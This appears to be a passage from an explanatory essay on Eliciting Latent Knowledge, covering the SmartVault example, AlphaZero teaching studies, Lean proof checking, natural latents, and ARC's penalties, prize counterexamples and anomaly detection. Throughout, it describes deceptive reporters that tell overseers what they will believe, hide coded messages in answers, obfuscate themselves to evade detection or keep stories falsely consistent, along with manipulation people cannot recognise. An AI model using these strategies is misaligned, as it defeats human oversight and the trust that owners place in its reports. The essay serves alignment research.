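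This produced many candidates, including known ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. The researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the teacher in the relevant positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not account for these concepts better than human games did, which left fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

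Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the trial with people. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

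| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move, bringing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first sends the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that would lose the game if the pawn had not moved.

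Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The study had only four players, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. All four studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group, and the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers think this less likely for players who routinely look for unusual ideas.

I think the study is real but modest evidence that people can acquire ideas from a superhuman system. The conditions were unusually favourable. The players were among the best in the world, the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to teach, and chess players and AlphaZero already share the board, the rules and the idea of winning. Even so, the players missed more than half of the final puzzles. A person who labels data for a reporter does not need a perfect score, because she can skip the cases she finds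 doubtful, but she has to know which cases she understands.

The study also bears on how much effort explanation takes. With a small set of examples and 50 passes through them, the earlier version of AlphaZero reached a level on those positions that had taken between 10,000 and 250,000 further iterations of self-play training. So once a system has found an idea, passing it on can take much less training than finding it did. But here one network taught another of the same design, and the second network also learned by gradient descent, so we can infer little about how much effort it takes to teach people.

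The grandmasters also learned without anyone being able to state what they had learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concepts in words but warn that their descriptions may not capture them fully, and it is not always clear what the examples of one concept have in common. This kind of learning may be enough for labelling, since an operator who has seen many examples of the memory fault might learn to recognise it without being able to say how it works.

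### Checking a result that nobody follows

People can sometimes get a correct label without learning how the AI reached its answer. Researchers can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the AI's prediction. A computer can check a mathematical proof that no mathematician has understood.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the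 main results had such a proof.

The manuscripts without a Lean proof show how much work the checker saves. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, found seven relevant, and found that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

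Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. With a Lean proof, he could learn that the theorem was true without understanding why. Such proofs also weaken the argument about how much computation a justification needs, at least in mathematics. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's figures for an earlier result, a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. These figures measure time, not computation, but they suggest that a justification a machine can check need not take many times more computation than the discovery.

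A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement follows from formal definitions. Someone still has to check that the statement expresses what the mathematicians meant. Suppose a definition contains two conditions that nothing can satisfy together. Any claim about all the objects it defines then has a valid proof, because there are no such objects. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten other results, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the model had translated the proofs into Lean. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* points out that the existence of Lean proofs does not mean that all ten prove what they are said to prove. To find out, a person has to read each statement and the definitions it uses. That is usually much less reading than the proof, but she has to understand every concept in them.

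People also have to judge whether a result is new and worth having. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), an advisory group of mathematicians whom OpenAI had consulted argues that people still need to understand published results and take responsibility for them, even when machines produce the arguments. A reporter could say whether a theorem is true without that understanding, but mathematicians need it to build on the theorem.

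Proof checkers could supply labels that no person could. Theorem 5.2 of Friedl and colleagues applies to evaluators who are right in training and wrong under some other condition, but a sound proof checker never accepts a false proof, however intricate. If an AI learns to imitate the checker, calling a formal claim proved exactly when the checker would accept the proof, its answers will be right even on problems far beyond human ability.

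No such checker exists for "Is the diamond in the room?" The owners could ask for a proof that a plan keeps the diamond safe, but the proof would be about a formal model of the vault. If stored numbers in that model change only when a program writes to them, the memory fault will let the thief in even if the proof is flawless. Rowhammer broke this assumption in real computers, so any security proof that relied on it stopped applying to those machines, even though the mathematics was still valid.

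A physical test does not depend on anyone's model. The owners could rehearse the plan with a piece of glass on the pedestal and then inspect the vault, which would give the reporter a correct label even if nobody understood the memory fault. This works only if they can safely try the plan in advance and the vault's AI cannot distinguish the rehearsal from the real thing. If the plan works only against real thieves, or if its failure would harm whoever inspects the vault, the owners have to decide without the test.

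## What should an honest AI say when its concepts are not ours?

A reporter that reads the predictor's conclusions still has to put them into words people use, and the predictor may have no variable for "diamond", "chair" or "person". Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, and they use "ontology identification" for the task of correctly matching the predictor's concepts to ours. They study it in the simple case where the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model such as a Bayes net. In 2021 they could not tell whether this task made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. They suspected that much of the rest lay in predictors that themselves learn or plan.

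### Finding a diamond in a grid

In the vault example, the predictor records what occupies each position (x, y, z). The direct translator finds the diamond in that record and checks which human description covers its position, such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack".

If the predictor is unsure, the translator adds up probabilities:

P(inside the vault) = sum of P(diamond at (x, y, z)) over all positions in the vault.

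Suppose the predictor gives a 2% chance that the diamond is on its pedestal, a 90% chance that it is in the street outside, and an 8% chance that it is at the airport. Only the pedestal is inside the vault, so the honest answer is that there is a 2% chance the diamond is in the vault, no matter how good the predicted picture looks.

The vault is an easy case because it doesn't move. A robber's pack moves, so the translator has to find the robber and then the pack among the same variables. If the variables record atoms, it also has to recognise a diamond from an arrangement of carbon atoms. Each step is still a function of the predictor's variables, but the function gets longer.

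### A world of cells and a world of objects

Christiano and colleagues work out a second translation in full, using John Conway's Game of Life. Its world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain these totals with a short list of objects. One kind of object has four cells and stays still. Another, which players of the game call a glider, has five cells and moves diagonally. The people label anything confusing "active" or "stable" and describe it with rough statistics, for instance that an active region emits a glider on 2% of steps.

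The predictor uses the rules of the grid but does not represent objects. It starts with possible histories of the whole grid, discards those that contradict the counts so far, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the count in one square rises by five, and people who see this are 95% sure that a glider has entered. The predictor leaves two possible histories with identical counts: either a glider crossed into the square (probability 0.3), or a neighbouring active region happened to spill five cells into it (probability 0.7). The direct translator adds up the probability of the histories that contain the glider's pattern at that place and time, and outputs 30%. The human simulator extracts the counts from each history, computes what a person would conclude from them, and averages the results. It outputs 95% because the counts are the same in both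 histories.

To recognise a glider, the translator has to store its shape. A glider fits into a box three cells wide and three high, so its shape takes only nine bits to describe. If the object instead filled a box of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, its shape could take up to a million bits, while people would still describe the object by its size, direction and speed. Christiano and colleagues expect the translator's store of shapes to grow in proportion to the number of cells, and the human account to grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the translator would then be longer than a complete description of how people reason. It may also need more computation, because it compares every cell with the stored shape while people work with coarse counts.

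The predictor's rules fit into one sentence, so the translator can be longer than the rules it translates. Christiano and colleagues consider such cases the worst for ELK. In these cases, a penalty on complexity does not necessarily favour the honest reporter.

It is unclear how far this carries over to real systems. In another of their examples, a reporter has to count the people in a room from a model built on rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields, and each new layer makes the translation longer. They admit that this is not very realistic, and that the layers must end somewhere because the physical world has finite complexity. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* adds that, even without these layers, translation may be hardest for the questions people cannot answer, because the predictor may also represent what people think, in a form that is easier to read than the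 facts.

### Lower, higher and messy

In both examples the predictor works at a lower level than people do, with positions or cells where people have diamonds or gliders. An AI could also work at a higher level. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about societies and the spread of ideas, without ever representing what any individual wants or believes. Such an AI should still be good at predicting what individuals will say. If someone asked it what a particular person wanted, a reporter could answer with what that person would probably say, without drawing on the principles. The grid contains the diamond's position, but this predictor may not represent what the person wants, so the reporter would have to derive it.

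Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not be recognisable to a person as concepts. They tentatively suggest that rules of thumb about how to think might be inseparable from beliefs about the world, or that the AI might reason directly from a mass of correlations that has no levels. In the language models of 2021, they recognised some structures, but there was a lot they could not recognise. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts, but also that some of the models' reasoning might have no short explanation.

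Wentworth and Lorell (2025) take a more hopeful view in *Natural Latents*, concluding that shared concepts are, to a large extent, the default. They point out that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Neural networks also seem to contain many representations that people can interpret, and researchers have successfully merged separately trained networks, which suggests that different networks arrive at similar representations. McGrath and colleagues likewise found human chess concepts in AlphaZero. This evidence makes a wholly alien AI less likely, but it does not ensure that an owner and the predictor share the one concept she needs on the night of a theft.

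### Many dictionaries fit the same answers

Suppose a correct translation exists. The developers still have to tell it apart from all the others that fit the same training answers.

A logician might describe training as a search for an interpretation that assigns parts of the predictor to words such as "diamond" and "pedestal" and makes the labelled answers true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, whatever their author meant by them. A reporter could therefore match the labels while using "diamond" for something unrelated to diamonds.

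More labels help against accidents of this kind. If a predictor has a billion yes-or-no features, and each agrees with any given label half the time by chance, about 10⁹ / 2²⁰, or roughly 950, of them would match all of the first 20 labels. With 40 labels, there would probably be none left. A reporter that can combine features has many more candidates, so it takes more labels to rule out the ones that match by chance.

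Labels cannot rule out a wrong meaning that matches them for a reason other than chance. A feature of the predictor that represents "people will believe that the diamond is in the room" would match every label, just as the human simulator does, because the labels record what people believe.

One could instead look for a translation under which the world behaves as people expect. *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, the first write-up of the problem that Christiano and colleagues know of, proposed something similar. Roughly, it matches the states of two models so that matched states lead to matched states. Christiano and colleagues object that tampering defeats this approach. In state X, the diamond is gone and the camera replays old footage, while in state Y, the diamond is on its pedestal on an ordinary night. People expect Y to produce one picture of a diamond after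 another, and X produces the same pictures. Translating X as Y therefore matches the human model's predictions perfectly, so the method selects it over the correct translation, "a situation in which the sensors look like Y".

Christiano and colleagues hope that people would recognise the right translation if they could see the predictor's model. They compare this to receiving a gift from aliens who run our universe as a simulation. The aliens hand over the code, a computer that can run it, and a program that turns the result into video of us walking around and talking. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code unaided, but they might need only a few years to find the parts of it that correspond to everyday things. Once someone found the true correspondence, it might "click into place".

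If a dictionary clicked, that would be real evidence that it was right, because a wrong dictionary seldom makes sense of thousands of unrelated facts at once. But a dictionary based on what people will believe also agrees with everything people expect, so it might click too. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with hoping for a click. They want to describe how people would recognise a correct translation of any model they might receive, in enough detail to convince themselves that a team with enough time could do it. Developers could use that description to train the reporter. Without it, they would have to judge reporters by whether the answers look right.

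### When two models must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They begin with a problem made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. Their theorem concerns two modellers, Alice and Bob, who both predict two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with hidden variables, called latents. The theorem uses three conditions.

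- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once one knows the latent, so the latent accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy:** one can work out Alice's latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Any moderately large portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of one portion are almost no help in predicting those of another some distance away.

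Given agreement and mediation, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" direction holds because everything that connects X₁ and X₂ goes through Bob's latent. Alice's latent can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it belongs to what connects them, and Bob's latent must determine it. For the "only if" direction, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. X₁ alone must therefore determine Alice's latent if the guarantee is to cover that choice. By the same argument, X₂ alone must determine it too.

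*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to reading a neural network. Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large network whose internal workings are messy. If a researcher finds activity in the network that accounts for the connection between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, that activity must approximately encode the die's bias, even if nobody designed it to.

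The conditions rarely hold exactly, but the result survives small errors in mediation and redundancy. Let ε_med be the error in mediation and ε_red the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent when one knows only X₁ or only X₂. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Bob's latent then leaves at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

To apply this guarantee to the vault, suppose it has two cameras, someone tampers with each independently on 5% of nights, and the diamond is in the room on 90% of nights, as before. The two pictures are related only through whether the diamond is there, so ε_med is zero. Before anyone looks, there are 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, and seeing either picture reduces this to about 0.045 bits. Any model that gives the two pictures the same probabilities and accounts for their connection must therefore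 determine whether the diamond is there, with at most 0.09 bits of uncertainty remaining.

A model whose only latent is the first camera's picture easily meets this bound. Its 0.045 bits of uncertainty come entirely from nights when the camera shows a diamond, and it is wrong on the five in a thousand when the diamond is gone. The theorem guarantees a shared concept only as far as the pictures distinguish the two cases, but the owners want to know about the cases that the pictures do not distinguish. Better observables would help, such as two physical tests that a fake would almost never pass. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* likewise suspects a connection with the familiar problems of deception.

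The theorem's other conditions also limit its use for ELK. It assumes that the two models agree exactly about the chosen observables, though they may disagree about everything else. It therefore does not cover the things the SmartVault predicts better than people do, which are what make it useful. Natural latents do not always exist, and *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will need more complicated structures that combine several of them. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists, and that translation may be too long to learn, as the translator for the Game of Life can be.

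### Which unknown facts need reporting?

Translation is less of a problem under narrow elicitation, because the AI only has to answer clear questions in concepts people already have. A more ambitious version would also require the AI to explain new concepts, settle borderline cases, or warn people of influences they would reject if they understood them.

As with the diamond on the screen, Christiano and colleagues want a narrow reporter to say whether an appearance came about in the ordinary way. Suppose a forecast shows people living healthy, ordinary lives. The cameras could be recording people whom the AI has kept safe, but they could also be recording a moving picture in front of the lens, automata, trained actors, or real people whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. The reporter does not have to explain the substitute. It may say that the footage came about by chance, or for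 reasons humans cannot understand, and either answer is enough for the owner to reject the plan.

Four cases test where this boundary lies.

Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it whether this is the same chair she sat on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, even though nothing in its model stays the same, because people use "the same chair" to explain why the chair looks as it did. If someone had secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, it would be plainly wrong to answer that this is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. If someone had instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, it would be debatable whether it is the same chair, but that answer would still be wrong because something has happened to it.

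Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause influenza, but its owners believe that bad air, or miasma, does. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the owners ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to say yes, because something real produces the pattern of illness that people use the word for. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, it should say no. They admit that the human concept is too poor to support firm verdicts, and would not count a failure here against a training method. The case is also hard for Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty, which relies on the AI's own probability for the statement. The AI has no belief about bad air, so its "yes" is honest only if "miasma" means whatever causes this pattern.

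**Machines in neurons.** Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice. A narrow reporter may attribute the answer to chance, because people have no better explanation of such choices and would treat an unknown machine like any other unknown detail of brain chemistry. If Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people do have an explanation, which is that he learned it and is answering honestly. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the word, the reporter must not give that explanation.

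If an AI assembles a strawberry on a plate, atom by atom, a narrow reporter does not have to settle whether it counts as a strawberry, because nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms do. But it must answer correctly when someone asks where the thing came from. An ordinary strawberry comes from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier strawberry, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The assembled strawberry has no such history, and the reporter must not claim that it does.

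Narrow elicitation therefore lets the AI leave out how a theft works, what germs are, whether a copy counts as the real thing, and anything people would regard as noise. The last omission is the most dangerous. For example, Christiano and colleagues would not ask the AI to mention machines that fill someone's neurons and could influence them, as long as the machines are not yet doing much.

### Could narrow answers be enough?

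Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want until later. Keeping people safe should not involve borderline cases. If it is ever unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and the AI should have avoided that future.

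An owner still needs a way to choose between plans whose effects go far beyond what she understands. She cannot ask "How good are the consequences?", because that isn't a narrow question. In outline, Christiano and colleagues suggest the following.

1. The owner compares the people to whom she could hand over her decisions, usually versions of herself a day later, under the different plans the AI is considering. She asks narrow questions about what happened to each of them. If one version missed a meal and another did not, she will probably prefer the one who ate.
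2. The AI predicts whom her chosen successor would choose in the same way, then whom that person would choose, and so on for many steps.
3. It takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

Each person judges only a short stretch of time, but later people may have learned enough to judge the distant future. The AI mostly needs to see that these later people will want to be alive and to have resources and options, whatever they decide to do with them. It does not need to know their opinions in detail.

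This assumes that it is reasonably easy to keep people safe while the AI gathers resources for them, that people are content for it to wait while they make up their minds, and that both the people and the AI reason fairly well. Small errors can also build up. If each daily handover had one chance in a thousand of going irreversibly wrong, fewer than 3% of chains would last ten years without a failure. Christiano and colleagues reply that people run the same risk without AI, since everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. That reply is fair for ordinary mistakes, but less so if somebody is trying to cause them.

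### Manipulation that nobody can recognise

Suppose the owner watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has designed to make people value paperclips. Five years later, she decides to devote her life to making them. She was safe and well fed throughout, and neither she nor anyone else could see that something was wrong. The chain of successors then leads to someone who wants paperclips, and the AI helps her make them. A narrow reporter gives no warning, because it is not required to distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people do not understand.

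Christiano and colleagues expect that the methods they are exploring could not make an AI report every influence that its owner would not approve of. Their tentative answer instead relies on manipulation being rare unless someone chooses their actions very carefully. Before she watched anything, the owner would have been indifferent between this advertisement and many others. Suppose there were 1,000 of them, and only the version of her who saw this one ended up wanting paperclips. An AI that follows the actual owner would make paperclips, but one that averages over what all 1,000 versions want would not, because the other 999 don't want paperclips. The averaging AI doesn't have to detect any manipulation or know how it works.

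Averaging can also go wrong without manipulation. Suppose most atmospheres other than our own drive people mad, but so gradually that an observer notices nothing wrong. An AI that averages over many possible atmospheres will treat the mad conclusions as normal and the sane ones as an anomaly. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have the AI set the average aside when there is evidence that one situation most resembles the conditions people are adapted to. The AI then has to judge which differences between situations matter, though the researchers think cautious and fairly simple reasoning might be enough at first.

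The AI might also find it easier to make future people easy to satisfy than to get them what they want. To remove that incentive, Christiano and colleagues would have people outside a possible future evaluate it, so that manipulating the people inside could not improve that future's score.

The AI must also predict what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently, which is harder. An AI that compares its own plans already makes such predictions about itself, but making them about someone else's alternatives may be a further problem that ELK does not solve. The averaging also works only if manipulated versions of the owner are rare among the possibilities. If most of the 1,000 advertisements came from marketers who all wanted people to buy more, the average owner would want to buy more, and the AI would mistake that for her considered judgement.

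Christiano and colleagues claim only that the idea is plausible enough to justify further work on methods that cannot recognise subtle manipulation. If the idea fails, a narrow reporter could still tell the owner that her diamond is gone, but a powerful AI could not safely rely on her answers about whom to trust.

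## Can training favour the honest reporter where the labels are silent?

Even narrow answers are useful only if training produces the direct translator, and the labels people can supply do not distinguish it from the human simulator. But the outcome also depends on the inductive bias of gradient descent, which developers can change deliberately. The usual way is regularisation, which adds a penalty for some unwanted property of the network:

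total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty.

The answer loss compares the reporter's answers with the labels, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If two reporters match every label, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss, however small the difference. If people made thirty predictable mistakes in the labels, the translator has a higher answer loss than a reporter that reproduces those mistakes, and its penalty has to be enough smaller to make up the difference.

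Theorem 5.2 applies only if training favours neither reporter, so a penalty that reliably favoured the translator would also put training outside the theorem's scope. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a difference in how the reporters compute their answers. They considered five penalties and found a counterexample to each.

### Shorter, faster or earlier

A penalty on complexity looks promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole human model and a way of reasoning with it, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. If developers trained a separate reporter just to answer where the diamond is, the translator would need only a few definitions, but the simulator would still need most of the human model.

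As in the Game of Life, this penalty stops working when the predictor is large enough. Suppose the human model takes a million bits to describe and the translator needs one bit for every thousand variables in the predictor. The translator is then shorter only if the predictor has fewer than a billion variables.

A penalty on computation time relies on a similar contrast. The simulator has to reason through the human net to answer even one question, while the translator may only have to look up the answer. A predictor with 10¹³ variables could again make the lookup slow. But the breaker needs a further assumption here, because a best-effort simulator also has more work to do when the reasoning is hard. The translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, which may save more time as predictors get larger.

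The breaker therefore assumes that the training cases require only fairly easy reasoning. Very hard cases do not necessarily help the builder, because both reporters might fail on an encrypted message, for example. The builder needs cases that take the simulator a lot of computation and the translator little, with no other shortcut that would save the simulator even more time. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset, and wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones.

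Their next penalty uses the order in which the predictor works things out. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later tears. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator also needs the predictor's forecast of the tear, because a person who sees the tear will realise what happened. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation that goes into the variables it reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, or it could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the work itself.

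The breaker replies with a more careful thief, who first tries to make the camera permanently show the diamond, and steals it only if that works. Once he has tampered with the camera, it may still be unclear whether he will take the diamond, but it is already clear that people will believe it is safe. A bad reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it finds a proof that either the diamond will stay or people will believe it has stayed. In training, where people are right, this rule gives correct answers, sometimes sooner than the translator can.

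### Dictionaries and consistent stories

A translator is specific to one predictor, as a dictionary is to one language. It might check whether the diamond is in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in another predictor. The human simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that stores these in the same way. Developers could give a reporter a larger penalty the more predictors it gives plausible answers for.

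A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by including a description of the predictor it expects. If it finds that predictor, it simulates a person, and otherwise it answers with nonsense. It then works with exactly one predictor, as the translator does. A complexity penalty would count the length of the description, but a predictor with an enormous number of variables can still follow simple rules, so its description may be short enough for the bad reporter to remain simpler than the translator.

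The last penalty compares answers across different situations. Two nights might have almost identical actions and footage, except that the edge of a thief's screen is just visible on one of them. A reporter that describes tampering on that night and an undisturbed vault on the other is probably reporting what people can detect. If developers penalise such patterns, a bad reporter has to keep its answers consistent with situations it has not seen. There are far too many of these to check, so telling the truth might take the least computation.

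The breaker answers with a reporter that aims to look consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story always passes the checks, because otherwise consistency alone would reveal the truth. They also suspect that such a story sometimes takes little computation to find, since the checks depend on the human model and don't get harder as the predictor grows. They call this argument "very far from watertight". This counterexample and the one about computation time are therefore the weakest of the five. A penalty that combined speed with consistency would at least make the bad reporter's task harder.

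At the end of 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change how the problem was understood. The other authors had different views. They at first thought the core of the problem was to find any loss function that favoured the translator. After working through these penalties, they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical ones.

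### What the prize contest produced

The contest in early 2022 tested that optimism. The Alignment Research Center paid $274,000 in total, for 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. It then described new counterexamples that defeated the winning proposals.

Several entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. If two nights have identical footage but only one had a theft, the simulator has to give the same answer for both, while the translator gives different ones. But a reporter can vary its answers without being accurate, by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates random choices. Suppose a person who saw the footage would be 99% sure that the diamond was safe. The bad reporter answers "gone" on about one such night in a hundred, and the seed determines which nights those are, regardless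 of whether there was a theft.

Other entrants wanted to detect the human simulator by its model of human reasoning. Such a model should be easy to adapt to other predictions about people, so developers could penalise reporters that are useful for those predictions. The counterexample is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator, which scrambles its calculations so that nobody can use them for anything else. Many cryptographers think it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals only what the program does. If the simulator is much simpler than the translator, even a scrambled version may be simpler than the translator. ARC did not argue that ordinary training would tend to produce such a simulator.

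Most of the prizes went to proposals that needed a more elaborate counterexample.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's state | True answers contain a lot of useful information | The reporter hides a code in its answers to questions that people cannot settle |
| Penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes only slightly | If thieves put up a screen ever faster, the simulator's answer flips once people can no longer see them do it | A predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, and adding "not" is a small change |
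| Compress the predictor's state so that it no longer shows what people will believe | The reporter lacks the material for simulating a person | The compression itself simulates a person and keeps only the conclusions |
| Train a series of reporters with gradually stronger predictors | It may be easier to update an honest reporter than to replace it | A new way of predicting appears, and the reporter adds a simulator for that part |
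| Find the smallest edit to the predictor's state that changes one answer, then see whether the other answers fit | People know what the edit was supposed to change | The edit leaves a coded message, and the reporter simulates a person who knows what it says |

The approach in the last row would create a complicated situation in which people know the answer because they chose it, something labels cannot provide. In the counterexample, the reporter finds out what they chose, which removes that advantage. Many of these counterexamples assume that human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, so they would not apply to a predictor that already reasons in roughly human terms.

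### Making the predictor use human concepts

*ELK Proposal* tries to make honest translation useful to the predictor by routing part of the predictor's reasoning through a simulated person, who can help only if she knows what is going on. The design assumes a perfect simulation of the human net, which training leaves unchanged.

1. The predictor receives the first part of the video and the actions, and reasons about them in its own terms.
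2. An encoder, a trained component, writes the predictor's conclusions into the simulated person's net.
3. The simulated person reasons for a while, and a decoder passes her conclusions back to the predictor, which finishes its forecast.
4. The encoder then writes the predictor's final state into her net, and the reporter reads the answers from there.

Training rewards accurate forecasts as well as correct answers. Suppose the system has 100 reasoning steps, and the simulated person gets 30 of them. If the encoder tells her only what a viewer would conclude from the forecast footage, she adds nothing the predictor could use, and the system wastes those 30 steps. If the encoder tells her that the thief has reached the door, she can work out some of what happens next. The honest encoder should therefore lead to better forecasts.

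An encoder might be honest in step 2 and then simulate a viewer in step 4, when the answers matter. To prevent this, the proposal randomly varies when the predictor hands over and how long each side reasons. It also lets the simulated person keep reasoning before the reporter reads her net. The encoder then has little information about whether it is helping with a forecast or an answer.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found a counterexample that these changes do not remove. The encoder could compute what extra, imaginary cameras in the vault would show and write that footage into the simulated person's net. The extra footage would help her reason, so the forecasts would improve, and she would answer correctly in every training case. But under some plans the imaginary footage would be wrong too. If the memory fault affects every camera of a certain type, and the imaginary ones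 are of that type, they would all show the diamond in place even though the predictor has computed that it is gone.

The proposal therefore shows that the simulated person needs useful information, which is less than the whole truth. *ELK Proposal* accepts the counterexample and estimates a 90% chance that every simple design of this kind has one. That is compatible with Christiano's 50%, since a worst-case solution need not be simple.

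### Has the picture appeared for the usual reason?

After the contest, the Alignment Research Center turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, an approach that may not need a translator. Christiano described it in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers would look for familiar outputs that arise in an unfamiliar way, even if neither the output nor the situation looks odd. On ordinary nights, the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond for some reason in its computation. If developers could find that reason, they could check whether it also accounts for the picture on a new night.

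In the hardware case, the usual reason the forecast shows a diamond might be that light from a stable arrangement of atoms reaches the camera and the screen shows the newest frame. In the plan with the rhythmic motors, the changed digits make the computer fetch an old frame. The forecast still shows a diamond, but the usual reason no longer explains it. A detector could therefore reject the plan without naming the fault, translating the predictor's physics into human terms, or establishing that the diamond is gone.

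A real predictor would have many reasons for forecasting a diamond, and the training cases might include some undetected tampering. ARC's method allows for this with a tolerance ε, which must be larger than the share of training cases in which the diamond appears for a bad reason. Any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the diamond's appearances in training is "plausibly good". On a new night, the method flags the picture if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

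Here is an invented example with ε = 0.1%.

| Why the forecast shows a diamond | Share of training cases | Can a plausibly good set leave it out? | Result on a new night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light from the diamond, main lamps on | 97% | no | accept |
| Light from the diamond, night lamps on | 2.98% | no | accept |
| Light from the diamond, emergency lamp on | 0.01% | yes | flag |
| Old footage after a memory fault | 0.01% | yes | flag |

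The method catches the memory fault but also raises a false alarm about the emergency lamp. It would also flag any mechanism that never operated in training, because such a mechanism belongs to none of the sets. ARC considers false alarms about rare but ordinary mechanisms mild and thinks they can be managed, for instance by making ε smaller.

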